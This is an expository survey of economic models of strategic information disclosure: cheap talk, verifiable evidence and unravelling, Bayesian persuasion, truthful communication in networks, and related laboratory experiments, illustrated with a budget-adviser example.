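# Strategic disclosure of private information in networks of agents who seek influence

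## Agents, private information and influence

Strategic disclosure is the choice of what to tell and to whom, by someone who cares what the listeners will do with the information. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, at first with one sender and one receiver. Later work extends the problem to networks, where each person knows something the others do not and can speak directly to only some of them.

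Suppose an adviser's colleague must set next year's budget for a programme. The amount the programme needs is equally likely to be anything between zero and 1 million dollars, so without more information he will choose 500,000. The adviser then reads an audit which shows that the programme needs only 300,000. She values the programme more than he does, and whatever it needs, she would like the budget to be 200,000 higher. If she shows him the audit, he will set the budget at 300,000, but if she says nothing and he infers nothing from her silence, he will set it at 500,000, which is exactly what she wants.

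### The terms

The *state*, written θ, is the fact on which the right decision depends, which here is the programme's true need. A *signal* is a piece of private information about the state. It may reveal the state fully, as the audit does, or only partly. In the model in *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013), θ lies between 0 and 1, and each agent privately sees a signal that equals 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Someone who learns of a single 1 and has no other information raises her estimate of θ from 1/2 to 2/3; a single 0 lowers it to 1/3.

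An agent's *bias*, b_i, is the fixed gap between the action the agent wants taken and the action that matches the state. The adviser's bias is 0.2, measured in millions, and her colleague's is zero. A *network* is the set of links between agents who can communicate directly, and linked agents are *neighbours*. *Influence* is the change that an agent's disclosure or silence makes in another agent's decision or opinion. The adviser keeps the budget 200,000 higher by hiding the audit, and that difference is her influence.

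To predict what such agents will do, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, specifically a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no agent can gain by changing only their own strategy, and everyone revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, wherever the rule applies. The rule does not always apply. If the strategies never lead to silence, it does not determine what a listener should conclude from silence, even though the agents' choices can depend heavily on what he would conclude.

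Agents in these models usually know one another's biases. This assumption is less plausible for people who have just met, but Squintani (2025), in *Strategic Disclosure in Networks*, defends it for his main application, politics. He argues that career politicians know each other's ideological views and platforms well.

### Why agents want influence

In the standard payoff, agent i loses (y − θ − b_i)² when somebody takes decision y in state θ, so a decision twice as far from i's ideal, θ + b_i, causes four times the loss. Importantly, i bears this loss even when someone else takes the decision. Galeotti and colleagues sum it over every agent's action. They have in mind national governments, whose environmental or military policies affect their neighbours, and the divisions of a firm.

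If a colleague j has a different bias from agent i, j's decision will miss i's ideal by the difference between their biases, even when j knows the state perfectly. Agent i cannot change j's bias, so in this model i can influence j's decision only by changing j's estimate of the state. Without the spillover, i would have no reason to do so. Squintani points out that most earlier work on learning in networks assumes either that agents' choices do not affect one another or that their goals agree, so agents in those models have no reason to mislead their neighbours.

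Influence can also be scarce because communicating takes effort. *Communication and Influence* (Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat, 2011) studies agents who want to coordinate their actions and must exert effort to speak clearly and listen carefully. Influence in this model is how far one agent's local circumstances affect another agent's action, and effort limits it because the model rules out any manipulation of messages. In models of strategic disclosure, talking usually takes no effort, and the speaker's motive limits influence instead.

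### The two parts of the loss

The squared loss splits into two parts, and much of the theory rests on the split. Let d be the agent who takes the decision. To minimise her own expected loss, d forms the best estimate m of the state from what she knows and then adds her bias, choosing y = m + b_d. Agent i's miss is therefore

y − θ − b_i = (m − θ) + (b_d − b_i).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (m − θ)², plus (b_d − b_i)², plus a cross term, 2(m − θ)(b_d − b_i). If d updates correctly, her estimate is neither too high nor too low on average, so the cross term averages out to zero. What remains is

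expected loss of i = residual variance + (b_i − b_d)².

*Residual variance* is the uncertainty about the state left when d decides, averaged over everything d might have learned. With several decision makers, both parts are sums over all of them.

In the budget case, a colleague who never sees an audit faces a residual variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The adviser's expected loss is 0.083 + 0.04 = 0.123. If audits always reach him, the variance falls to zero and her expected loss falls to 0.04.

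### Wanting disclosure in advance, and hiding the fact later

What agents say can change the residual variance but not the squared difference in bias. The residual variance enters every agent's loss in the same way, so before anyone has learned anything, the adviser and her colleague both want him to see every audit. Squintani draws this conclusion for any single decision. Galeotti and colleagues similarly find that when there are many decisions at once, the equilibrium that is best in advance for one agent is best for all.

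The result requires each agent to care equally about everyone's action. If agents cared more about their own actions, they could disagree over which partial pattern of communication is better, since each would want the information sent to her. They would still agree on full disclosure, because it minimizes every decision maker's residual variance simultaneously.

Once the adviser has read the audit, the average over all possible audits is no help to her. She compares a certain loss of 0.2² = 0.04 if she shows it with a loss of (0.5 − θ − 0.2)² if she keeps quiet and the budget stays at 0.5. Silence is better whenever θ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. In Squintani's general condition, an expert biased upwards relative to the decision maker gains by withholding states between x̂ − 2(b_e − b_d) and x̂, where b_e and b_d are their biases and x̂ is the decision maker's estimate on hearing nothing. The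 lower limit exists because even a biased adviser can find a budget excessive. If the need is only 50,000, she wants 250,000, which is closer to 50,000 than to 500,000.

Whether she profits from regularly hiding such audits depends on how her colleague interprets silence. If he never catches on and always answers it with 500,000, her expected loss drops from 0.04 to about 0.029. The average need behind a hidden audit is 300,000, so his estimate after silence is systematically too high and the split above no longer holds. If he knows exactly which audits she hides, he answers silence with 300,000, and her expected loss rises to about 0.045, worse than if she had shown him everything.

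Against a colleague who understands her incentives, then, she would like to bind herself in advance to full disclosure. She cannot, because the temptation arrives together with the audit, and a promise made beforehand does nothing to remove it. The failure is one of commitment. (His suspicion may do the work that her promise cannot, by forcing the evidence into the open, a process that economists call unravelling.)

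### Evidence, cheap talk and committed persuasion

The audit is *verifiable evidence*, meaning its holder can show or withhold it but cannot falsify it. Gieczewski (2021), in *Verifiable Communication on Networks*, describes the remaining temptation as lying by omission, where agents share the facts that suit them and pretend not to know the others.

Without the document, the adviser has only her word. Her message is then *cheap talk*, meaning that nobody can check it and sending it does not itself affect anyone's payoff. If her colleague believed whatever figure she named, she would name 500,000 when the need was 300,000, so he cannot take her figures literally. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on the subject, showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of possible states into intervals and reports only which one contains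 the truth.

With a bias of 200,000, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the need is below or above 100,000, and her colleague responds with 50,000 or 550,000. At a need of exactly 100,000 she wants 300,000, which is midway between the two responses, so they are equally good for her. A bias of 50,000 would allow three intervals, with boundaries near 133,000 and 467,000. Sobel and Crawford also found that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if asked before the sender learns the state. The two sides agree in advance in the budget case too.

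*The Limits of Verifiability*, a paper on senders who know more than their evidence can prove, shows that tying a sender's claims to her evidence makes her more credible but limits what she can express. Verifiability helps communication when preferences are far enough apart and hinders it when they are close.

A third body of work gives the sender a power that the adviser lacks. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender chooses in advance how information will be produced, and the receiver always learns the result. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt, facing a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and if the investigation were perfectly revealing, the judge would convict only them. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty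 defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those implicated are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The prosecutor must design an investigation before the facts are in, whereas the adviser must decide what to do with a fact she already has. The design problem is trivial for an agent with a fixed bias, because the split of the loss implies that she would commit to revealing everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how far this result depends on preferences with a second example, a lobbyist whose preferred policy moves by only a fraction α of any change in the socially best policy. The lobbyist commits to full disclosure if α is above one half and to none if it is below, however extreme the policy the lobbyist leans towards.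 An agent with a fixed bias wants the action to move one for one with the state, which is well inside the region of full disclosure, while the prosecutor's preferred action does not depend on the state at all.

The assumption that a sender can commit is sometimes realistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enrol patients. But in Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), a sender who publicly commits to one experiment can then run more in private and disclose only the results that help. If the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and selective disclosure could benefit the sender after the experiment that would otherwise be best, no equilibrium gives the sender the full value of commitment. Gieczewski notes that the assumption is even harder to defend on a network, because an agent already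 has her information when she meets the next neighbour.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, put all three kinds of communication into one laboratory game by varying whether the sender could lie and the probability that she was bound by a reporting rule she chose before learning the state. Their sender, like the prosecutor, always wants the same action. Theory predicts that more commitment makes cheap talk more informative and verifiable communication less so, until the two coincide at full commitment. The subjects moved in both predicted directions, but verifiable messages carried more information even under full commitment, partly because some senders behaved as if they had no commitment power.

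### Reasons to withhold

The adviser hides the audit to influence a decision by the person she is talking to. On a network, she may also withhold information from someone she would gladly inform, because that person will pass it on. In Gieczewski's example, citizens of a country in turmoil share news links online, including a video of the president taking bribes. A government supporter might trust a like-minded friend with the video but still not send it, worrying about who the friend will forward it to. The payoff in his model is again the squared loss, summed over all agents and over time, so here too everyone would have favoured full disclosure before learning anything.

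Agents may also withhold information to keep a competitive advantage. Persson, Roketskiy and Lee (2021), in *Circles of Trust*, analyse the spread of *rival* information, which is worth less to each holder as more people come to hold it. Someone who hears of a job vacancy does better if her friend never applies, even if she has no wish to distort the friend's view of the job. The squared loss cannot represent this motive, because it implies that a better-informed neighbour is, on average, good for everyone. Even if agents could commit in advance to sharing such information, they might not do so, because a person who expects to compete for the vacancy may prefer secrecy even before she hears of it.

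## Why silence can give an agent away, and when it does not

Once the colleague knows which audits the adviser hides, he answers silence with 300,000 instead of 500,000. This changes what she wants to hide. She would now rather show him an audit of 400,000, and she hides only those below 300,000, which average 150,000. If he answers silence with 150,000, she hides only audits below that figure, which average 75,000. Each further step halves his answer, and only an answer of zero gives neither of them a reason to change. She then gains nothing by hiding an audit, so she shows him every one.

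This is *unravelling*, and it brings the adviser's expected loss back to 0.04, the level under full disclosure.

### The argument and its premises

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the logic with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but he may label the box vaguely or leave it blank. Buyers conclude that a blank box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers therefore learn as much from a vague label as from an exact one.

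The general argument starts with sellers of different qualities who all make the same statement. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay a price between the values of the worst and best qualities in the group. The seller with the best quality can prove it at no cost and charge more, so he leaves the group. The best of the remaining sellers then has the same reason to leave, and so on until no two qualities share a statement. If buyers hear a statement they did not expect from anyone, they assume the worst quality consistent with it. This is a *sceptical belief*, the assumption that withheld evidence is whatever the sender would least like known.

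Grossman's seller is a monopolist who sells to each customer only once, which gives him the strongest motive to mislead them. He still discloses everything, so a law that compels disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman whose customers assume that any information he withholds is unfavourable.

The argument needs all of the following premises:

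- The sender has the evidence, and the receiver knows that she has it.
- She can prove everything she knows.
- Disclosure is free.
- The receiver knows which way she wants to push his decision, and the direction is the same in every state.
- Better evidence always earns a better response.
- The receiver reads silence sceptically.

### A sender who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) dropped the first premise. In their models, the sender sometimes has no evidence and cannot prove that she has none. An informed sender with bad news can then pass for an uninformed one.

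Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1], the sender has evidence of it with probability p, and she always wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. If silence leads to an estimate of x̂, she discloses any state above x̂ and hides any state below it, so her threshold t equals x̂.

The receiver can meet silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − p the sender has no evidence, and the state is 1/2 on average. With probability pt she has evidence of a state below t, and the state is t/2 on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

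x̂ = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Setting x̂ equal to t and rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

For p = 0.75, the threshold is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. The sender is silent with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 1/2. Half of these silences come from uninformed senders, for whom the average state is 1/2, and half from senders hiding a state that averages 1/6. The receiver's estimate after silence is the average of 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1/3, the same as the threshold.

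In general, the probability of silence, 1 − p + pt, simplifies to √(1 − p), so a small doubt about whether the sender is informed allows a lot of concealment. If one sender in a hundred lacks evidence, one in ten stays silent, and nine out of ten silent senders are hiding evidence.

The same threshold applies to the adviser, even though she does not want an unlimited budget. With a bias of 0.2, she hides states between x̂ − 0.4 and x̂, and when x̂ is 1/3 that range includes every state below it. If her colleague thinks there is a one in four chance that nobody carried out an audit, he responds to silence by allocating about 333,000, and she hides every audit below that amount. When there really is no audit, the programme gets 333,000 instead of the 500,000 that an uninformed but trusting colleague would have given it. Her silences also raise the residual variance to 0.037, from the 0.021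 it would be if she showed every audit she had. Her own expected loss rises from 0.061 to 0.077 as a result, so in advance she too would prefer to be able to prove that no audit exists.

Receivers can also be unsure how much evidence the sender has. In Jiang (2019), *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a hedge fund trades with internal money for a while before it opens to outside investors, who do not know when trading began. The manager can cut off the early part of the record but cannot remove individual weeks. However long a record she shows, investors cannot rule out earlier bad weeks.

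Oddly, she sometimes includes early losses that she could have cut. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of a blank record that a manager whose record was only slightly poor would do better to show all of it. (Jiang assumes that investors take an unexpected record at face value.)

An agent in a network can plausibly claim ignorance to one neighbour but not to another. When evidence travels along a chain, a listener who hears nothing may not know who withheld it.

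### When disclosure costs something

In Verrecchia (1983), the sender always knows the state but pays a cost c to disclose it. Checking the evidence may be expensive, or publishing it may help her competitors. With a uniform state, a sender at the threshold t gets t − c if she discloses. If she stays silent, the receiver estimates her state as t/2, the average of all states below the threshold. The two are equal at t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, she hides every state below 0.2, and the receiver estimates 0.1 after silence. A sender whose state is 0.15 knows that the receiver underestimates it by 0.05, but correcting him would cost her 0.1.

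Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat ignorance and expense as the same kind of obstacle to disclosure. The sender is a firm's manager, and only she knows her disclosure cost c. The market sets a price P for a silent firm, and the manager discloses her firm's value x only if x − c is at least P. In equilibrium, P therefore equals the average value of the silent firms, which are those with x less than P + c. The model reduces to Verrecchia's if everyone knows the cost, and to Dye's if the cost is either zero or infinite, because a manager with no evidence behaves like one whose cost is infinite.

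Bertomeu and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common belief, a disclosure cost does not always produce some silence. If the manager at the disclosure threshold stays silent, her firm is taken for the average of all worse firms, so her gain from disclosing is the gap between her firm's value and that average. When firm values are uniformly distributed, this gap shrinks towards zero as the threshold falls, and any positive cost eventually exceeds it. But if disastrous values are common enough, the gap may never fall below the cost. Every manager then pays to disclose, because her firm would otherwise be taken for a much worse one.

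They also fit their model to managers' earnings forecasts, which contain a substantial amount of bad news. Classical models, in which the disclosure cost is not random, rule this out. The estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely between firms. Their model also allows negative costs, such as a penalty for saying nothing, which would give a manager a reason to publish bad news.

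### When the receiver has only a few choices

Unravelling starts with the sender who has the best evidence, and it happens only if she gains by revealing it. In Milgrom's model the buyer can buy any quantity, so a slightly better opinion of the product leads to a slightly larger purchase. If the buyer has only a few options, the sender with the best evidence may already be getting the most she can without revealing it.

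Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product bundled with an add-on. Quality is uniform on [0, 1]. The buyer takes the bundle if she expects quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the seller profits only from the bundle. With full disclosure, he would sell it a quarter of the time. If he instead discloses only that quality is above 1/2 whenever that is true, the buyer expects 3/4 and takes the bundle, so he sells it half the time. A seller with quality 0.9 gains nothing by proving it, since he sells the bundle anyway. A seller with quality below 1/2 cannot prove anything that would change the buyer's mind.

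If the product alone earns half as much as the bundle, the seller does best by sending the same message for qualities between 0.25 and 0.3125 as for those above 0.6875. Quality across the two ranges together averages 3/4, and the buyer takes the bundle in both cases. The seller's expected profit is 0.5625 of the profit on a bundle, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

In both cases the seller does as well as if he could commit in advance to a way of producing information, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. He does worse than that when the product alone earns 60 per cent as much as the bundle, because the best committed plan would require some sellers with quality above 3/4 to sell the product alone, and they would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle. This problem does not arise in Shishkin and colleagues' setting when there are only two actions, a result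 they take from *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025).

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in all of these cases, as are many outcomes in between. The theory therefore allows for withholding when choices are few but does not predict how much will occur.

### When the receiver does not know which way to be suspicious

A sceptical receiver has to know what the sender would want to hide. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to want the budget 200,000 above the programme's need or 200,000 below it, and her colleague cannot tell which. If he chooses 500,000 when she stays silent, she hides needs between 100,000 and 500,000 when she wants more, and between 500,000 and 900,000 when she wants less. The hidden needs average 500,000, so his choice is correct and there is no unravelling. An adviser who wants more has an expected loss of about 0.029, exactly what she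 would have with a colleague who never suspected her.

Seidmann and Winter (1997) and Giovannoni and Seidmann (2007) considered senders whose bias changes direction with the state. For example, imagine an adviser who dislikes extreme budgets and wants the budget to move by only 40 per cent of any change in need, measured from the middle. At a need of 300,000 she wants 420,000, and at 700,000 she wants 580,000. If silence brings 500,000, she prefers it in both cases, and in fact at every other need as well. She always stays silent, so her silence carries no information, and 500,000 is the right response to it. (Her colleague could still force the evidence out by treating silence as proof of a need of zero, but if she never shows anything he has no reason to.)

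Suppose instead that the adviser exaggerates, wanting the budget to move by 140 per cent of any change in need. Unravelling returns, but her colleague should now read silence as a need of exactly 500,000. If the need is any other figure, she wants his estimate to be even further from 500,000 than the true need is.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can satisfy the other premises by design and so test whether people read silence sceptically. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had subjects play a simple disclosure game and asked them what they believed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on what she expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed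 information, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding unfavourable information was mostly a sensible response.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the sender has more evidence than she can show. They recruited 414 students, who each played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver, with a new partner every round. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, each equally likely, and the letters on some balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were marked A, 25 per cent B, 20 per cent C and 10 per cent D. In a yellow urn, these shares were reversed. The sender could show one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high.

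In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues test, the sender shows her best balls. The table grades each ball from 4 for an A to 1 for a D. A ball that the sender could have shown but did not counts as a D. The last column is the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess, which measures how much the receiver learns.

| Balls she may show | Balls drawn | Share of allowed balls shown | Average grade | Predicted grade | Predicted correlation |
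|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 2.57 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 2.52 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 3.52 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 3.98 | 0.24 |

When senders could show all their balls, they concealed more than the theory allows. The theory predicts that they show at least 78 per cent of the balls when they have one and at least 73 per cent when they have three. When they had plenty of balls to choose from, they almost stopped concealing and instead picked the good ones to show.

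Giving the sender more balls to choose from can at first help the receiver. If the sender chooses three balls to show out of ten, a sender with a red urn has about a 90 per cent chance of finding three As, while a sender with a yellow urn has about a 7 per cent chance. Three As are then strong evidence of a red urn. Out of fifty balls, even a sender with a yellow urn finds three As almost nine times in ten, so three As are very weak evidence of a red urn.

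Receivers were more sceptical of the same message when the sender had more to choose from, but their guesses were too high in every version of the game. They made smaller errors with unselected evidence than when the sender had concealed balls or picked the best ones. Concealing and picking led to errors of similar size, but picking caused more error overall because it happened much more often.

Senders nevertheless gave away more information than the theory predicts, especially when they had many balls. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive. This complicates the case for compulsory disclosure. Requiring senders to show the maximum number of balls allowed changes little when they have many to choose from, because they already show that many. Even when they have no choice of balls, the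 requirement can remove information, because some senders' silence honestly signals a yellow urn.

Receivers do not seem to learn about one fact from experience with another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which the sender could disclose two attributes rather than one. Senders revealed more bad news because they expected that showing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers became no more sceptical.

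A receiver's scepticism also depends on what they would like to believe. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) varied whether the hidden fact concerned the receiver's self-image or something neutral. Receivers were less sceptical than in the neutral games when scepticism would have led to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical when it would have led to a flattering one. A sender may therefore find it easiest to withhold information that the receiver would rather not know.

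### When proof gets in the way

In practice, people often show some evidence and make claims about the rest. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) gave senders two numbers between 1 and 9. The receiver wanted to accept if the numbers added up to at least 11, while the sender always wanted the receiver to accept. The sender made a claim about both numbers, but the receiver saw only one of them before deciding.

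When senders chose which number to reveal, they typically revealed the higher one and exaggerated the lower. Even so, receivers earned about as much as when they chose which number to check. Some senders admitted that their numbers were bad, so the most successful strategy against the senders in the experiment was to consider their unverified claims as well as the revealed number.

A sender can also inform a receiver better by telling him what she knows than by showing him evidence. Suppose the adviser wants the same budget as her colleague and knows that the programme needs 300,000, but her only document is an audit from an unusual year that points to 700,000. If she may communicate only through documents, she withholds the audit because it would mislead him. If she could tell him the figure, he would believe her because she has no reason to lie.

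*The Limits of Verifiability* finds that when preferences are close enough, full disclosure of the evidence is neither an equilibrium nor efficient. A well-meaning sender may therefore stay silent only because her evidence would mislead. If she can speak freely as well as show the document, she can put misleading evidence in context, as the adviser would by explaining that the audit covered an unusual year. If her bias were large, her explanation would not be very credible, since she would be tempted to call any inconvenient year unusual.

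## Telling the truth to one neighbour when claims cannot be checked

An adviser who has only her word can report any figure she likes. Her colleague's suspicion therefore cannot force her to tell the truth as it could if she had an audit, because withholding an audit reveals something. In Crawford and Sobel's model, she can credibly report only an interval that contains the true figure. In the equilibrium with the most intervals, her colleague does better on average the closer their preferences are.

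Galeotti and colleagues extended the analysis to groups in which every agent has private information and makes a decision. The state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each agent holds one 0-or-1 signal of the kind described earlier. All agents send messages at the same time, and then each makes a decision that affects everyone. In the version with private messages, an agent can tell one neighbour the opposite of what it tells another.

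The main analysis leaves out random messages. With only two possible signals, an agent can then either report her signal honestly to a listener, which makes the connection a *truthful link*, or *babble*, sending a message that does not depend on her signal. The number of agents who report truthfully to agent j is j's *in-degree*, k_j. Babbling is always an equilibrium, because a listener who expects it ignores the message, which leaves the sender no reason to be truthful. The main question is how much honesty an equilibrium can sustain.

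### When a lie overshoots

Someone who knows k signals, of which l are 1s, estimates the state at (l + 1)/(k + 2). Agent j knows his own signal and k_j honest reports, so he divides by k_j + 3. One false report among them shifts his estimate, and with it his decision, by

δ = 1/(k_j + 3).

Let agent i be one of the k_j agents whom j believes. Her bias exceeds his by g, and her signal is 0. If she reports it honestly, his decision will on average fall short of what she wants by g. If she reports a 1, his decision rises by δ and misses her ideal by δ − g instead. Her expected loss is the residual variance plus g² in the first case, and the same variance plus (δ − g)² in the second. The lie therefore pays if δ is less than 2g, and she tells the truth if

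|b_i − b_j| ≤ 1/(2(k_j + 3)).

When i has an upward bias and her signal is 1, a lie would lower j's decision, which she never wants. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a downward bias, with the signals reversed. The comparison between lying and telling the truth does not depend on the rest of j's information, so i does not need to know what the others have told him.

Suppose an adviser wants the budget to be 100,000 above the programme's need, and her signal is low. If she is her colleague's only truthful adviser and his own signal is high, her honest report leads him to choose 500,000. She would prefer 600,000, but a lie would lead him to choose 750,000, which is further away, so she is honest. If he instead believes three advisers, including her, and two of his four signals are high, her honest report again leads him to choose 500,000, but a lie would raise his choice only to 667,000.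 That is closer to 600,000, so she would lie, and because he can work this out, he ignores her.

When the bias gap is 0.1 and there are two advisers, a lie moves the decision exactly as far past an adviser's preferred action as the truth leaves it short. Two is therefore the largest number of advisers who can be truthful at that gap.

| Truthful reports to the listener | Shift caused by one lie | Largest bias gap allowed | Listener's residual variance |
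|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.013 |

The adviser from the budget example, with her bias of 0.2, could not credibly tell her colleague anything in this model. When she had read the audit, she could at least say credibly whether the need was above or below 100,000. Now she has only one weak signal, and a lie about it moves him by at most 250,000. She wants him to move by 200,000, so a lie would overshoot by at most 50,000, which is too little to deter her from lying. She is therefore less believable when she knows less.

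### Congestion

A single lie sways a listener less when he is better informed, so it is safer to tell. Galeotti and colleagues call this a congestion effect. Morgan and Stocken (2008) had already found it when many senders report to a single receiver.

Congestion limits what a listener can learn from people who do not share his aims. If every adviser differs from him by g, the condition keeps k_j + 3 at or below 1/(2g), so his residual variance cannot fall below g/3. A colleague with a thousand advisers who all want 100,000 more than he does learns no more than a colleague with two such advisers. The theory does not determine which two he believes, since any pair satisfies the condition.

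Truthful reports from like-minded agents also make it harder for a biased adviser to be believed. An agent with no bias gap can always be honest, however much the listener knows. But once two such agents report truthfully to the colleague, an adviser with a gap of 0.1 would be his third source, and he can no longer believe her.

Lies deceive no one in any of these equilibria. A listener who sees that an agent would be tempted to lie disregards what she tells him, so he does not get her information, and both of them are worse off.

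### Spreading information evenly

Agent j's residual variance is 1/(6(k_j + 3)). Each truthful report lowers it by less than the one before, from 0.014 for the first report to 0.004 for the fourth. Each agent's loss includes every decision maker's residual variance, so everyone gains more from a truthful report to a poorly informed agent than from one to a well informed agent.

Fewer truthful links can therefore be better for everyone than more. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with five agents whose biases are evenly spaced and at most 1/28 apart. In one equilibrium, agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 report truthfully to agent 3, and there is no other truthful communication. In another, agent 3 reports truthfully to agents 1, 2 and 4, and everyone else babbles. The two can be compared by the average of 1/(k_j + 3) across the five agents, where k_j is the number of truthful reports agent j receives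 and a lower average is better. The average is 31/105, or 0.295, with four links and 17/60, or 0.283, with three.

Neither of the two equilibria in the example is the best available. Under private messages, the truth-telling condition for a link depends only on how much that listener hears, so all seven links could operate at once, and everyone would prefer that. Agents have to choose between concentrating information and spreading it only if something else limits their communication, such as time or the cost of maintaining links.

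### Two groups

Suppose the agents belong to two groups, one with bias 0 and the other with bias b, and everyone is honest within their own group. A member of a large group already hears from many people who share her aims, which makes it harder for outsiders to be truthful with her.

*Strategic Information Transmission in Networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, gives the exact number. In the best equilibrium of this kind, each member of a group of size n_i hears the truth from 1/(2b) − n_i − 2 outsiders, rounded down to a whole number. If the result is negative, the number is zero, and if it exceeds the size of the other group, the number is the size of that group.

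With b = 0.04 and groups of eight and three, each member of the large group hears from two members of the small group, while each member of the small group hears from seven members of the large one. If the large group grows to ten and nobody's preferences change, its members hear from no one in the small group, while members of the small group still hear from seven in the large one. Members of small groups thus have more reason to mislead members of large groups than members of large groups have to mislead them, and information flows better from large groups to small ones.

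Sociologists use *homophily* for people's tendency to associate and exchange information with others like themselves. Differences in preferences alone would produce some homophily here. Group size adds to it, and honest communication between groups eventually breaks down as the groups grow.

### Moderates and extremists

Galeotti and colleagues also place the agents on a line, with equal steps between neighbouring biases. In the best equilibrium they describe, each agent hears from those whose biases are closest. An agent at the end of the line has close neighbours on only one side, so it has to look further along the line than an agent in the middle does.

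In an example with six agents, numbered in order of bias and spaced 0.045 apart, agent 3 hears the truth from agents 2 and 4. She cannot also believe agent 1, whose bias differs from hers by 0.09, because a third source can differ by at most 0.083. Agent 1 has only agent 2 close by, so a second source can differ by up to 0.1, and agent 3 is within that limit. Agent 3 therefore informs agent 1 but not the reverse, and agent 4 likewise informs agent 6. Moderates influence extremists by telling them the truth, but extremists have less influence on moderates, who are harder to sway and so more tempting to lie to.

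In this example, every agent receives exactly two truthful reports. More generally, agents' in-degrees differ little, and the share with the same in-degree approaches one as the number of agents grows. When people with evenly spread views communicate through private cheap talk, no one becomes a hub who knows everything.

### When agents want to match each other

Agents in this model care about each decision separately. Two agents with the same bias can always be honest with each other, wherever they sit in the network. This changes if agents also want their own action to be close to their neighbours' actions.

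*Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026) studies agents who have no bias but want both to be right about the state and to match the agents they are linked to. Honesty is an equilibrium if the network consists of separate *cliques*, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else and to nobody outside. All members of a clique see the same signals and choose the same action, so a lie could only push a neighbour away from the action the liar wants.

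Honest reporting can fail with just three agents in a line. Agent 2, in the middle, hears from both ends, while agent 1 hears only from agent 2. In Pin's example, where all signals are equally precise and agents care equally about accuracy and matching, agent 1 would give her own signal a weight of 0.3 if everyone were honest. Agent 2, who has more information, would give it a weight of only 0.2. Agent 1 would like agent 2 to respond to it more strongly, so if agent 2 expects honest reports, agent 1's best message overstates her signal by a quarter. For a signal of 1, the exaggeration lowers her expected loss by only about a third of one per cent, so even a mild dislike of lying might outweigh the gain.

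Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Says What*, find a similar problem in the same three-agent network, which they call a star. The state is the sum of the agents' signals. In the star, reports can remain coarse even when all three agents have the same preferences, because the two outer agents do not see each other's reports. In a complete network with public messages, reports become almost fully informative as the agents' biases converge.

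Agents who can choose their links therefore have a reason to form closed groups, and Pin shows that they sort themselves by the precision of their signals. The agents with the most precise signals link to each other and stop adding members when one more is no longer worth the cost of the extra links. Those with the most precise signals among the remaining agents then form the next group. No set of agents could do better for themselves by breaking away, but a different network would often be better for society as a whole.

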